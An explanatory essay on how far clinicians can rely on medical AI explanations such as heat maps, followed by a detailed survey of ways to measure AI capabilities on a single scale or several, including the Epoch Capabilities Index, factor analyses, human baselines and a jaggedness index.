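
A network may be excellent with one patient and wrong with the next, so doctors need to know when to rely on it. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible, so that clinicians can review it. In a randomized study published in JAMA in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether this transparency keeps clinicians from being misled by a bad model.

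The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read short descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. Each participant was to see two patients without AI, then three with predictions from a sound model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. One bias was to predict pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the participants to see heat maps along with the predictions.

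Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time. The table gives the change from this figure in percentage points.

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model's harm was much larger than the sound model's benefit, and the heat maps did not prevent it. Seeing heat maps with the biased model had an estimated benefit of 2.3 points (95 percent confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heat maps may have helped a little or hurt slightly, but they are unlikely to have undone most of the harm.

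The biased models' faults were visible in their heat maps. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the maps for the age-biased model highlighted features such as low bone density, which is a sign of old age and irrelevant to pneumonia. Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to understand both what a heat map means and what this particular one shows. Clinicians, who have to make a decision about one patient with one map, were also in a much worse position than DeGrave and colleagues, who could change an X-ray and rerun the network a thousand times.

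The university's article calls such explanations a debugging tool, but here the users were expected to do the debugging. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) points out that engineers tend to want explanations of a model's inner workings, while clinicians care about whether its output makes medical sense. It describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that relied partly on whether a priest had visited. Any clinician can see what is wrong with that because the explanation identifies the fact the model used, whereas a warm patch on a collarbone requires more interpretation.

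Tschandl and colleagues found the same vulnerability without using heat maps. They asked 302 people, most of them dermatologists or dermatologists in training, to diagnose skin lesions with and without the network's estimated probability for each type of lesion. Accuracy rose from 63.6 to 77.0 percent with the probabilities. The researchers then altered the network's output to favour a random wrong answer in cases where it had been right. The median change in accuracy went from a gain of 9.5 percent to a loss of 6.3 percent, and the altered output misled experts too.

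When experts were confident in their own diagnosis, they gained nothing from the network, and Tschandl and colleagues suggest that they should ignore it in those cases. Experts can follow that rule without any explanation of the network. The rule would help beginners less, because they tended to accept the network's answer even when they had felt sure of their own.

Later research has not made the case for heat maps much stronger. The May 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* judged only eight of the studies it examined (15.7 percent) to have a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5 percent accuracy alone, 87.7 percent with AI predictions, and 88.5 percent when they also saw saliency maps. The gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant. In another, 97 clinicians gave Grad-CAM explanations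 high ratings for trust. Given Jabbour's results, those ratings are not very reassuring, since a clinician who trusts a biased model is worse off than one with no model.

### Learning a sign from a network

Doctors have had more success learning from networks, though the gains are modest. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) set out to teach ophthalmologists to tell men's retinas from women's.

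They trained a VGG-16 network, the same design that had taught people to identify birds, on fewer than 5,000 retinal pictures. Its AUC was 0.73 on new pictures from a Vancouver hospital, far below the 0.97 that Poplin and colleagues reported. They then made Guided Grad-CAM maps and images that exaggerated whatever the network associated with each sex. The exaggerated male retinas had more prominent blood vessels and sharper optic discs.

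Guided Grad-CAM had failed the sanity checks of 2018, so its maps alone would be a poor basis for teaching anyone. Delavari and colleagues used them only to suggest ideas. They listed 14 possible differences, such as darker tissue around the optic disc in men, and measured each one in 100 photographs that the network had never seen. Nine were statistically significant, and five of those held up in 400 further photographs. Men had a darker area around the disc, more coverage by vessels in one quarter of the retina, and longer vessels with more branches and branching points.

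The retesting matters because a medically plausible idea can still be false. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) collects arguments on whether explanations can lead to discoveries. One example is that drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats made medical sense after a heart attack but increased deaths. Nine of the 14 ideas about retinas failed at one of the two stages, including the idea that men have a larger optic disc, which had looked convincing in the first 100 photographs.

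The lesson took about 15 minutes. Participants saw a short presentation on the differences and then practised on 50 pairs of photographs, choosing which one in each pair was the man's and finding out whether they were right.

| Group | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 26 ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 65.9% |
| 31 people without training in eye medicine | 52.0% | 66.2% |

The task was to pick the man's photograph from a pair, so these percentages are directly comparable to an AUC. The learners went from guessing to about 0.66, not far below the small network's 0.73. They remained far below the best networks' 0.97, so people still cannot detect most of what those networks can.

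Years of looking at retinas made no difference to how much people learned. Delavari and colleagues suggest that the hard part is finding the right feature, and that anyone can learn it once someone points it out. But the study had no group that practised with feedback but didn't see the presentation, so the practice alone may account for some of the improvement.

Identifying a patient's sex from a retinal image has little direct use, since medical records already include it. It was a convenient test because every dataset records the patients' sex. Delavari and colleagues hope to use the same method to find early signs of diseases such as Alzheimer's in the retina.

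Tschandl and colleagues had found in earlier research that AI was much better than experts at diagnosing pigmented actinic keratoses, which are skin lesions caused by long exposure to the sun. Grad-CAM maps later showed that the network relied more on the skin around the lesion for this diagnosis than for others. The researchers realised that the surrounding skin would also be sun-damaged, and that doctors probably missed this because they concentrated on the lesion.

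Medical students correctly diagnosed 32.5 percent of these keratoses before researchers taught them to check the background for sun damage, and 47.3 percent afterward.

The heat maps in this case looked much like those of a faulty network. The network that told huskies from wolves by the snow was faulty because it relied on the background, and one fault in the COVID-19 networks was that they relied on the edges of the picture. Tschandl and colleagues could tell that the background was a real clue here because they knew what causes the disease. The clue could still mislead, since people with sun-damaged skin get other lesions as well, and a student might start to diagnose keratoses too often. That does not seem to have happened. Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler report in *Human and artificial intelligence make a great team* that the students also became more accurate on pigmented lesions overall.

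## One number for AI models: the case for a single scale

Most of the networks in the medical studies did one narrow job. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, attempt almost anything a user can put into words. Despite this range, their scores on different tasks tend to rise together. A model that beats another at mathematics usually beats it at programming too, and this pattern is the best evidence for a single scale of AI ability.

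Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how pairs of benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) rank the models tested on both. The median rank correlation was 0.73. For pairs from the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, it was 0.79. For pairs from different categories it was still 0.68, which is high for tests meant to measure different things.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

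Benchmarks go out of date quickly. Early models score zero on hard benchmarks, and recent models get nearly everything right on easy ones, so no single benchmark can compare models released many years apart.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by linking benchmarks through the models they share. Suppose models A and B both took an old test, and B and C both took a harder new one. A and C have no test in common, but B's two scores show how much harder the new test is, which is enough to compare A with C. The paper uses 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of what a complete table would contain.

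Epoch AI publishes an updated version of this work, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Each model has a single number, its capability $C$. Each benchmark has a difficulty $D$ and a slope $\alpha$. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that links them:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The curve of score against capability is S-shaped, nearly flat for models far below or above the difficulty and steepest in between. The Elo formula for Go and chess has the same form, with the opponent's rating in place of the difficulty. The main difference is that each benchmark has its own slope, and a steeper slope separates models of similar capability more sharply.

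For example, ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. For a model with an index of 150, the exponent is −0.21 × (150 − 145.4), or about −0.97. Since $e^{-0.97}$ is about 0.38, the expected score is 1/1.38, or 72 percent. WeirdML, which sets unusual machine-learning problems, has the same difficulty but a slope of only 0.08, so the same model should score 59 percent.

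| Model's index | Expected score on ARC-AGI | Expected score on WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 25% | 39% |
| 145 | 48% | 49% |
| 150 | 72% | 59% |

Software estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by looking for the values that best match the actual scores. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, is at 130 and GPT-5, released in 2025, is at 150. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports an index of 154 for Gemini 3 Pro, with an uncertainty range of about 152 to 158.

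The formula fits well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for an average of 81 percent of the variation in models' scores. Ho and colleagues also compared their capability estimates with a measure they had not used to produce them, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. The estimates, which combine many tests into a single number for each model, predicted time horizons better than most individual benchmarks did, accounting for 85 percent of the variation (on a logarithmic scale) compared with a median of 62 percent.

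A single scale also lets researchers answer some questions for the first time. For example, the best score on the index began to rise almost twice as fast around April 2024. Researchers could hardly have detected this change with a benchmark that models master within a year or two.

How much a given rise in score matters is a separate question. *General capability and capabilities generally*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that benchmark scores could relate to what people care about in almost any way. It suggests that for an autopilot, the last fraction of a percent may be all that counts, while a system that makes scientific breakthroughs could be transformative even if it rarely succeeds. So even a perfect ranking of models would not show when one becomes reliable enough to deploy, and the three-stage framing treats that reliability as part of being on par with humans.

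### How much one dimension explains

Another way to test for a single scale is principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of test scores, called the first component, that captures as much as possible of the differences between models. It then finds a second component that captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. If the first component captured everything, you could work out all of a model's scores from one number.

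Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that the first component captures about half of the variation in the data behind the index. All of its main weights are positive, so models that do better on one of these benchmarks tend to do better on the others. The second component, which is only borderline significant, is high for models that are good at multi-step work on a computer but relatively poor at video, images and the hardest mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, hence the nickname "Claudiness". Those models date from 2024 and 2025, so the pattern may not hold for later ones.

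Several analyses from 2026 found an even larger first dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports a general factor, a single statistical dimension that explains most of the differences between test-takers across many tests. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyses versions of leading models on a shared set of tests, four of which imitate paid work or the use of software tools. *AGC-Bench* (2026) covers creativity, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) uses a handful of well-known benchmarks.

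| Analysis | Models | Tests or areas | Share of variation on the first dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79.4% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 | 81.5% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

According to Krakauer, the first component of a set of mental tests typically captures 40 to 60 percent of the variance in people's scores. By this measure, language models fit a single scale better than people do.

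The percentages differ partly because the number of tests differs. If there are $K$ tests and every pair has the same correlation $\rho$, the first component's share is

$$\frac{1 + (K - 1)\rho}{K}$$

With Zhu's 12 tests and average correlation of 0.79, this gives a share of 81 percent, close to the actual figure. If the correlation is 0.6, the share is 70 percent with four tests but only 61 percent with 40. Even four unrelated tests would give 25 percent. Krakauer's 90 percent comes from only five tests, so it is less impressive than it looks beside Epoch AI's half, which comes from a larger and more varied collection that includes games and video.

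The correlation between test scores also depends on which models are included, especially how far apart their release dates are. Suppose three old models score 20, 21 and 22 on one test and 22, 21 and 20 on another, while three new models score 80, 81 and 82 on the first and 82, 81 and 80 on the second. Within each generation, the models that do better on one test do worse on the other, but the correlation across all six is above 0.99 because the new models score so much higher on both.

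A similar but much smaller effect appears in the real data. Zhu also calculated that the first factor accounts for 74.5 percent of the variation the tests share, and 59.6 percent after an adjustment for release date. The size of the drop is very uncertain, with an interval from a rise of about 5 points to a fall of about 33. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) argues that the dominant factor in such analyses is largely a proxy for model size. According to Zhu, removing the part of each score that size predicts lowered the average correlation between tests in that study from 0.64 to 0.48.

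The general factor is still real, since newer and larger models are better at most things. But someone choosing between two models released in the same month would learn less from a single number than they might expect from the headline percentages. Krakauer's figures support this. On four tests, the first component's share fell from 92 percent among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64 percent among those released from September 2024, though the later group had only four models.

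The methods also differ. Epoch AI filled in missing scores with estimates from similar models, whereas Zhu used only models with scores on every test. None of the percentages is therefore the definitive share of AI ability that is general. In every analysis, though, the first dimension is much larger than the second.

The smaller dimensions still contain some information. When Zhu predicted models' scores on each of the four work-like tests from their scores on all the others, a plain average accounted for 77 percent of the variation. Using three factors instead raised this to 81 percent, but the advantage disappeared with other prediction methods, which fitted the data less well.

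A small average deviation of a few percent can hide large deviations on particular tasks. Claude models did better than their index predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that tests working out where a photograph was taken, while Google's Gemini models did the opposite. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* calculates separate versions of the index for mathematics, software and cybersecurity, and describes how a model could score 160 for mathematics and 155 overall. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, five more points on the index can raise the expected score from 50 to 74 percent.

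### One deep ability or many that rise together

Epoch AI offers two explanations of why one dimension dominates benchmark scores. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that each take their own work to improve, but developers raise them all at once because customers want them all. The scores would look much the same in either world.

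Both explanations are plausible. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else, as we would expect in the contingent world. Early language models, by contrast, learned only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, yet they beat specialised programs at many language tasks. The Claudiness dimension is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Claude's developer had concentrated on programming and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is probably stronger evidence, since they would have less reason to buy data for each industry if one ability covered them all. But they might buy such data even if training in one area carried over well to others.

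In the deep world, faults in very different areas should shrink together as the index rises. In the contingent world, a model with a very high index could still fail at something simple that its developers had never worked on, so somebody would have to look for such faults area by area.

A good way to check whether a single scale holds would be to give models an unusual test that they have not trained on and see whether their scores follow the general dimension. Such a test is hard for outsiders to choose because they don't know what was in a model's training data. Tests that the best models fail also attract more attention than tests with unsurprising results, which could make models look less general than they are.

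One candidate is EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether models learn from experience. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models struggle with it. Low scores alone don't settle the question, because a test can be hard for every model and still rank them in the usual order. The results would favour the contingent world if models with a high index did no better than models with a low one.

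Haznitrama and colleagues found both kinds of result when they adapted three psychological tests for ten models. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, as the deep explanation predicts. But for one part, in which the model completes a pattern of shapes in a picture, the correlation was only 0.09. Ten models are too few for much confidence in either number, and the truth may well lie between the two worlds.

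### Why the scale does not place people

Even if a single underlying ability explained every difference between models, people would not necessarily have a place on the same scale. Suppose three models and a group of people do two tasks, each marked out of 100.

| Test-taker | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 10 |
| Model B | 75 | 25 |
| Model C | 90 | 40 |
| People | 50 | 90 |

A single number is enough to rank the models. Each model scores 15 points higher than the last on both tasks, so the correlation between the tasks is 1 and the first component captures 100 percent of the differences. Subtracting 50 from a model's score on task 1 gives its score on task 2.

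People don't fit this pattern. Their task 1 score puts them below Model A, at a level where a model would get 0 on task 2, but their task 2 score puts them above Model C, at a level where a model would need 140 out of 100 on task 1. Averaging the scores doesn't settle where people belong, because the result depends on the weights, as it did with birds and questions. Equal weights put people first, and a weight of 0.9 on task 1 puts them last. The models stay in the same order under any positive weights, because C scores higher than B on both tasks, and B scores higher than A on both.

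If later models kept gaining 15 points on task 2, they would pass people on that task after four more steps, and they would already be ahead on task 1. Only then would AI be stronger than people whatever the weights. Until then, the index could rise steadily for years without any moment at which AI drew level with people.

Analyses of models alone cannot reveal this problem, because they measure only differences between models. A weakness that all models share does not create a second dimension. In the Epoch Capabilities Index, it would raise the affected benchmarks' difficulty, which means difficulty for models. For example, reading an analogue clock would have counted as hard in 2025, although people found it easy. The original index includes no groups of people, but *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds them as extra test-takers.

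Psychologists call the missing condition measurement invariance, which means a test measures the same thing in different groups. Its strong form requires that a model and a person with the same underlying ability have the same expected score on each task. *Position* (2025), a paper on giving human tests to AI, explains that comparisons between populations are invalid without it, and shows that a personality test lacks it for people and language models. The toy example lacks it too, since a model that scored 50 on task 1 would score 0 on task 2, while people score 90.

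Real models seem to resemble each other the way the toy models do. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) estimates eight abilities for six models from Google and OpenAI, using about 19,500 test questions. It rates how much of each ability each question demands, then finds the ability levels that best explain a model's right and wrong answers.

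The paper calls the shapes of all six profiles "remarkably similar". Factual knowledge, language and social understanding were consistently strong. Planning, reasoning about how to use things, and keeping track of objects were weak. On the study's logarithmic scale, the models' overall averages ran from about 2.6 to 3.7, while the averages for each ability ran from 0.3 to 5.6. The main exception to the similarity was planning, where Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 4.25 and the next best model only 2.37.

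The shared shape of the models' profiles fits the idea that models differ mainly in level, but it could partly come from the measurements. Prunty and colleagues do not assume that a high level of one ability is equivalent to a high level of another. A harsher scale for keeping track of objects than for factual knowledge would by itself make all six models dip in the same place. Giving the same questions to people would help settle this. If people's profiles had the same dips, the scales would be the likely cause. Otherwise, the dips would be a real feature of the models. The researchers suggest this test but have not yet done it.

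In the paper that reports the 75 percent general factor, Haznitrama and colleagues also tested people, though only nine to eleven of them. People got about 44 percent on pattern puzzles written as text, while people in an earlier study got 81 percent on the picture version. The models, by contrast, did better with text than with pictures. Across the versions of the three tests, eight of the ten models had strengths and weaknesses that were unrelated to people's or tended to be the opposite. The other two, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had patterns that resembled people's about as closely as people's resembled each other's.

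## Measuring models and people on the same tests

One way to put people on the same scale as AI models is to treat a group of people as one more test-taker. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* does this by adding published human scores to the data behind the one-number index. Its four main groups are average people, who are mostly online workers or other non-specialists; skilled generalists, who have an advanced education but not in the subject of the test; domain experts, who specialise in that subject; and top performers, who are the best individual test-takers.

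When the lab included every test, average people came out above both skilled generalists and domain experts. Part of the trouble is that the index judges a test's difficulty by how models do on it. Online workers got 77 percent on ARC-AGI, the coloured-grid puzzles. Given the difficulty and slope that Epoch AI reports for those puzzles, that score corresponds to an index of

$$C = 145.4 + \frac{1}{0.21}\ln\left(\frac{0.77}{0.23}\right) \approx 151$$

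This is slightly higher than GPT-5. But online workers got only 34.5 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects where guessing gives 25 percent. Any model near GPT-5's level would do far better, so no single number fits both of the workers' scores.

Missing scores made the ranking worse. Skilled generalists had mostly taken hard science exams such as GPQA Diamond, on which people with or working towards doctorates in other fields got 21.9 percent, slightly less than guessing would get. Few generalists had taken the easy tests that raised average people's place in the ranking. When the lab assumed that generalists and experts would get 100 percent wherever average people got more than 90, most of the expert groups moved back above average people.

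More data would therefore largely correct the ranking of the human groups. But models would still often answer doctoral chemistry questions while failing common-sense ones, which people rarely do.

The lab's main results use 30 of the 38 tests, leaving out eight that people find easy: ARC-AGI, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, PIQA, SimpleBench, TriviaQA, VPCT and WinoGrande. Without those eight, the human groups ranked in the expected order. By this measure, the best models passed average people in December 2022, skilled generalists in February 2024 and domain experts in May 2025. These dates apply only to technical and scientific tests. Even on those, committees of domain experts and top performers scored higher than GPT-5, the strongest model in the lab's data.

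### Four abilities instead of one

In September 2026, the lab published a new version that keeps all the tests and gives every test-taker four abilities. It includes nine groups of people, among them committees and two groups of high-school students. Each test has a difficulty and four weights, which set how much each ability counts towards the score. If $\theta_1$ to $\theta_4$ are a test-taker's abilities, $a_1$ to $a_4$ the test's weights, $d$ its difficulty and $g$ the score from pure guessing, then

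$$\text{expected score} = g + \frac{1 - g}{1 + e^{-(a_1\theta_1 + a_2\theta_2 + a_3\theta_3 + a_4\theta_4 - d)}}$$

An example with two abilities shows why this helps. Suppose a puzzle test has a weight of 2 on puzzle ability and 0 on knowledge, a four-option multiple-choice exam has a weight of 2 on knowledge and 0 on puzzle ability, and both have a difficulty of 2.

| Test-taker | Puzzle ability | Knowledge | Score on puzzles | Score on exam |
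|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 2 | 0 | 88% | 34% |
| Model | 1 | 2 | 50% | 91% |

The person wins one test and the model wins the other, which a one-number index cannot reproduce.

The formula adds the abilities together, so a strong one can make up for a weak one. On a test that weighted puzzles and knowledge equally, the model would beat the person. Many real tasks need several abilities at once, so a strong ability does less to make up for a weak one. The lab tried a formula that accounts for this, but the software did not converge on an answer.

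The software used the scores to group the tests, and the lab then named each of the four abilities after the tests that depend on it most.

| Ability | Tests that mainly define it | Best models in late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract and visual puzzles, such as ARC-AGI-2 | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Exams in biology and chemistry, research-level mathematics | Above every human group |
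| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks such as programming and freelance work | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | Older, mostly easy question sets | Unknown, as no leading model has taken the main ones |

The three-stage framing gives no single purpose for explaining these models. It implies that developers should have explained the same models to teach people in science, to build trust on long tasks and to debug the models on puzzles. Someone who asks a chatbot to plan a chemistry experiment may depend on its abilities in all three areas in one conversation.

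A statistical model with four abilities fits the data much better than a model with one. On a standard measure of how well a statistical model predicts scores it was not fitted to, the four-ability version was about 1,000 units better, with a standard error of 33. It also did better than a three-ability version. Most of the scores come from AI models, though, so some of this improvement must reflect differences among AI models rather than between AI models and people.

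The models' lead in science is the clearest result, although it is mostly a lead in scientific knowledge. The best model scored 80.9 percent on a chemistry test where specialists with doctorates scored 43.3 percent, and 94.6 percent on GPQA Diamond, where specialists scored 81.2 percent. The lab points out that such exams reward recall across a whole field, whereas a working chemist knows a small part of chemistry very well. A model with this lead could teach a chemist many facts, but the scores are weak evidence that it could teach anyone how to do research.

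### How much the human side depends on assumptions

The four-ability index has scores for only 6 percent of the possible pairs of test-taker and test, about six per test-taker. With so few scores, many combinations of abilities and weights fit the data equally well, and repeated runs of the software produced different sets of abilities. The lab had to add two assumptions to get consistent results. The milder assumption is that each new model in a family is probably better than the last, though contrary scores can outweigh it.

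The index also assumes that a domain expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist at everything, and that a committee is at least as good as one of its members. The assumption about experts is reasonable for exams in their own subject, but the lab lists no expert scores for the three tests that define fluid intelligence. The finding that experts are still ahead of models on puzzles therefore depends heavily on the 98 percent that science and engineering graduates scored on ARC-AGI, and on the assumption that experts would do at least as well.

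Even with both assumptions, four of the ten final runs placed people differently, higher on puzzles and much lower on long tasks. In those runs, the best models were still below the average person on puzzles and close to passing every human group on long tasks. Both placements fit the scores equally well. Only the science result was nearly the same in all ten runs, so the other two comparisons are rough estimates.

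Some of the human groups are also very small. On one mathematics test, the skilled generalist group is a single computer science student who does not especially like mathematics and scored 40 percent. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90 percent on the same test. The lab counted the medallist as a top performer in its first version and as a domain expert in the second.

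The comparison also depends on how a group of people is scored. Individual online workers got 77 percent on ARC-AGI, but a panel got 98 percent when a puzzle counted as solved if at least two participants had solved some part of it within two tries. A model scoring 85 percent would be above the first human baseline and below the second.

Newer results suggest that ability on long tasks also varies by type of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that the company's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of tasks in writing the software that runs finished models.

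METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, also updated its measurements that month. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Progress on tasks that a computer can check has continued at an exponential rate, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models still lag on tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

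Even with four abilities instead of one, then, each is still an average over quite different tasks.

### Google DeepMind's jaggedness index

Researchers often call AI's uneven abilities "jagged", a term used in a 2023 study of consultants. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure this jaggedness. It defines a model as jagged if its strengths and weaknesses are distributed very differently from people's. A model that was equally far ahead of people on every task, or equally far behind, would be perfectly smooth.

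They start by measuring how far a model is from the human average on each task, in human standard deviations. If $x_i$ is the model's score on task $i$, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the average and standard deviation of people's scores, then

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Values above 3 count as 3, and values below −3 count as −3, so that one extraordinary score cannot swamp the rest. The jaggedness index $J$ is the standard deviation of these values over all $N$ tasks, where $\bar{z}$ is their average:

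$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i - \bar{z})^2}$$

Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two Google models and two tests. The AIME is a 15-question mathematics contest for strong high-school students, and ARC-AGI serves as a test of visual reasoning.

| Model | Test | People's average | Standard deviation | Model's score | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
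| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ARC-AGI | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the average of 1.99 and −1.02 is 0.49, and both values are 1.50 away from it, so the index is 1.50. For Gemini 3 Pro, the average is 1.38 and the index is 0.91. Gemini 3 Pro is therefore better overall and less jagged, mainly because its score on the puzzles rose by 34 percentage points.

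With two tests, the index is half the gap between the two values of $z$. A fall in the index can show that one large gap shrank, but not that the model became less jagged in general, since a different pair of tests might show the opposite. Morris and colleagues present the numbers as an illustration and do not endorse these particular tests.

The tests' maximum scores also lower the index. A model can score at most 15 on the AIME and 100 percent on the puzzles, which limits $z$ to 2.50 and 1.57 respectively. Any model with full marks on both would have an index of 0.47. As models approach full marks, they will look smoother on these tests, even if their mathematics continues to improve much faster than their visual reasoning.

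The choice of human group also affects the result. Morris and colleagues compare the models with contest-level students in mathematics, whom they treat as experts, but with ordinary people in visual reasoning. Most adults would do very badly on the AIME, so if they were the comparison group in mathematics, both models would probably reach the limit of 3 in that subject, and the index would rise to 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.26 for Gemini 3 Pro. The mixed comparison therefore makes the models look smoother than a comparison with ordinary people in both subjects would.

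The human baseline for the puzzles matters even more for Gemini 3 Pro. Its score of 75 percent is comfortably above the human average of 64.2 percent, but slightly below the 77 percent that the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab uses. The two averages probably come from different sets of puzzles, so neither is wrong. If the baseline is 64.2 percent, Gemini 3 Pro beats the average person in the comparison group on both tests, so it is ahead however the tests are weighted. If the baseline is 77 percent, it narrowly loses on the puzzles, and whether it is ahead overall depends on the weights.

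Morris and colleagues suggest showing such profiles to users, so that people can trust a model more on some tasks than on others, though they admit that the extra information might be confusing. A profile would support appropriate trust by showing where a model tends to fail. It wouldn't explain the model's answers or the causes of its failures, so developers who wanted to fix a weakness would need something else.

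### Profiles with ten parts

Two other proposals cover far more than a pair of tests. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult. It uses a leading theory of human mental abilities to divide intelligence into ten parts, each worth 10 points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
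|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 gets 29 of 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 8 of 30 for vision and the two kinds of long-term memory. Its total of 57 describes neither group of abilities well. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total could mislead, because a system could score 90 overall with no points for storing memories and so have a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the full profile of scores.

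Hendrycks and colleagues also describe "capability contortions", workarounds in which one ability can hide the lack of another. A model that cannot store new memories can reread a very long record of earlier work each time, which looks like remembering until the record gets too long. A model that retrieves facts unreliably can search the internet. These workarounds make it harder for users to see where a weakness begins, because the model works well up to that point.

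A system can get at most ten points for each ability, and matching an educated adult is enough to get all ten. The scoring can therefore show whether a model has caught up with such a person, but not whether it has become stronger. GPT-5 would get the same full marks in mathematics if it were level with an educated adult or far better.

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, avoid that limit by using percentiles. Their ten parts include attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking). For each part, they would give the same tasks to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, then calculate what percentage of the people the system outperforms. They have not yet scored any real systems this way, and they consider existing tests inadequate for several of the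 ten parts.

The two proposals treat tools differently. Hendrycks and colleagues regard internet search as a cover for poor memory, while Burnell and colleagues would test a system with its built-in tools because people will use it that way. So even a model's capability profile depends partly on who needs it. The first approach is more useful to a developer looking for faults inside a model, and the second to a user deciding whether to rely on the finished product.

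### People are uneven too

One objection is that nobody is equally good at everything. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that beats the median person on all ten abilities, which most people could not do. If the abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. People who are good at one tend to be good at the others, so the actual share would be higher, but still below half.

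Morris and colleagues accept that people are uneven, so they compare models with the average of a group rather than with any one person. A model with the same strengths and weaknesses as the group counts as smooth. Jaggedness in this sense means having a pattern of abilities that would be unusual for a human, so a model can be jagged even though people are uneven too.

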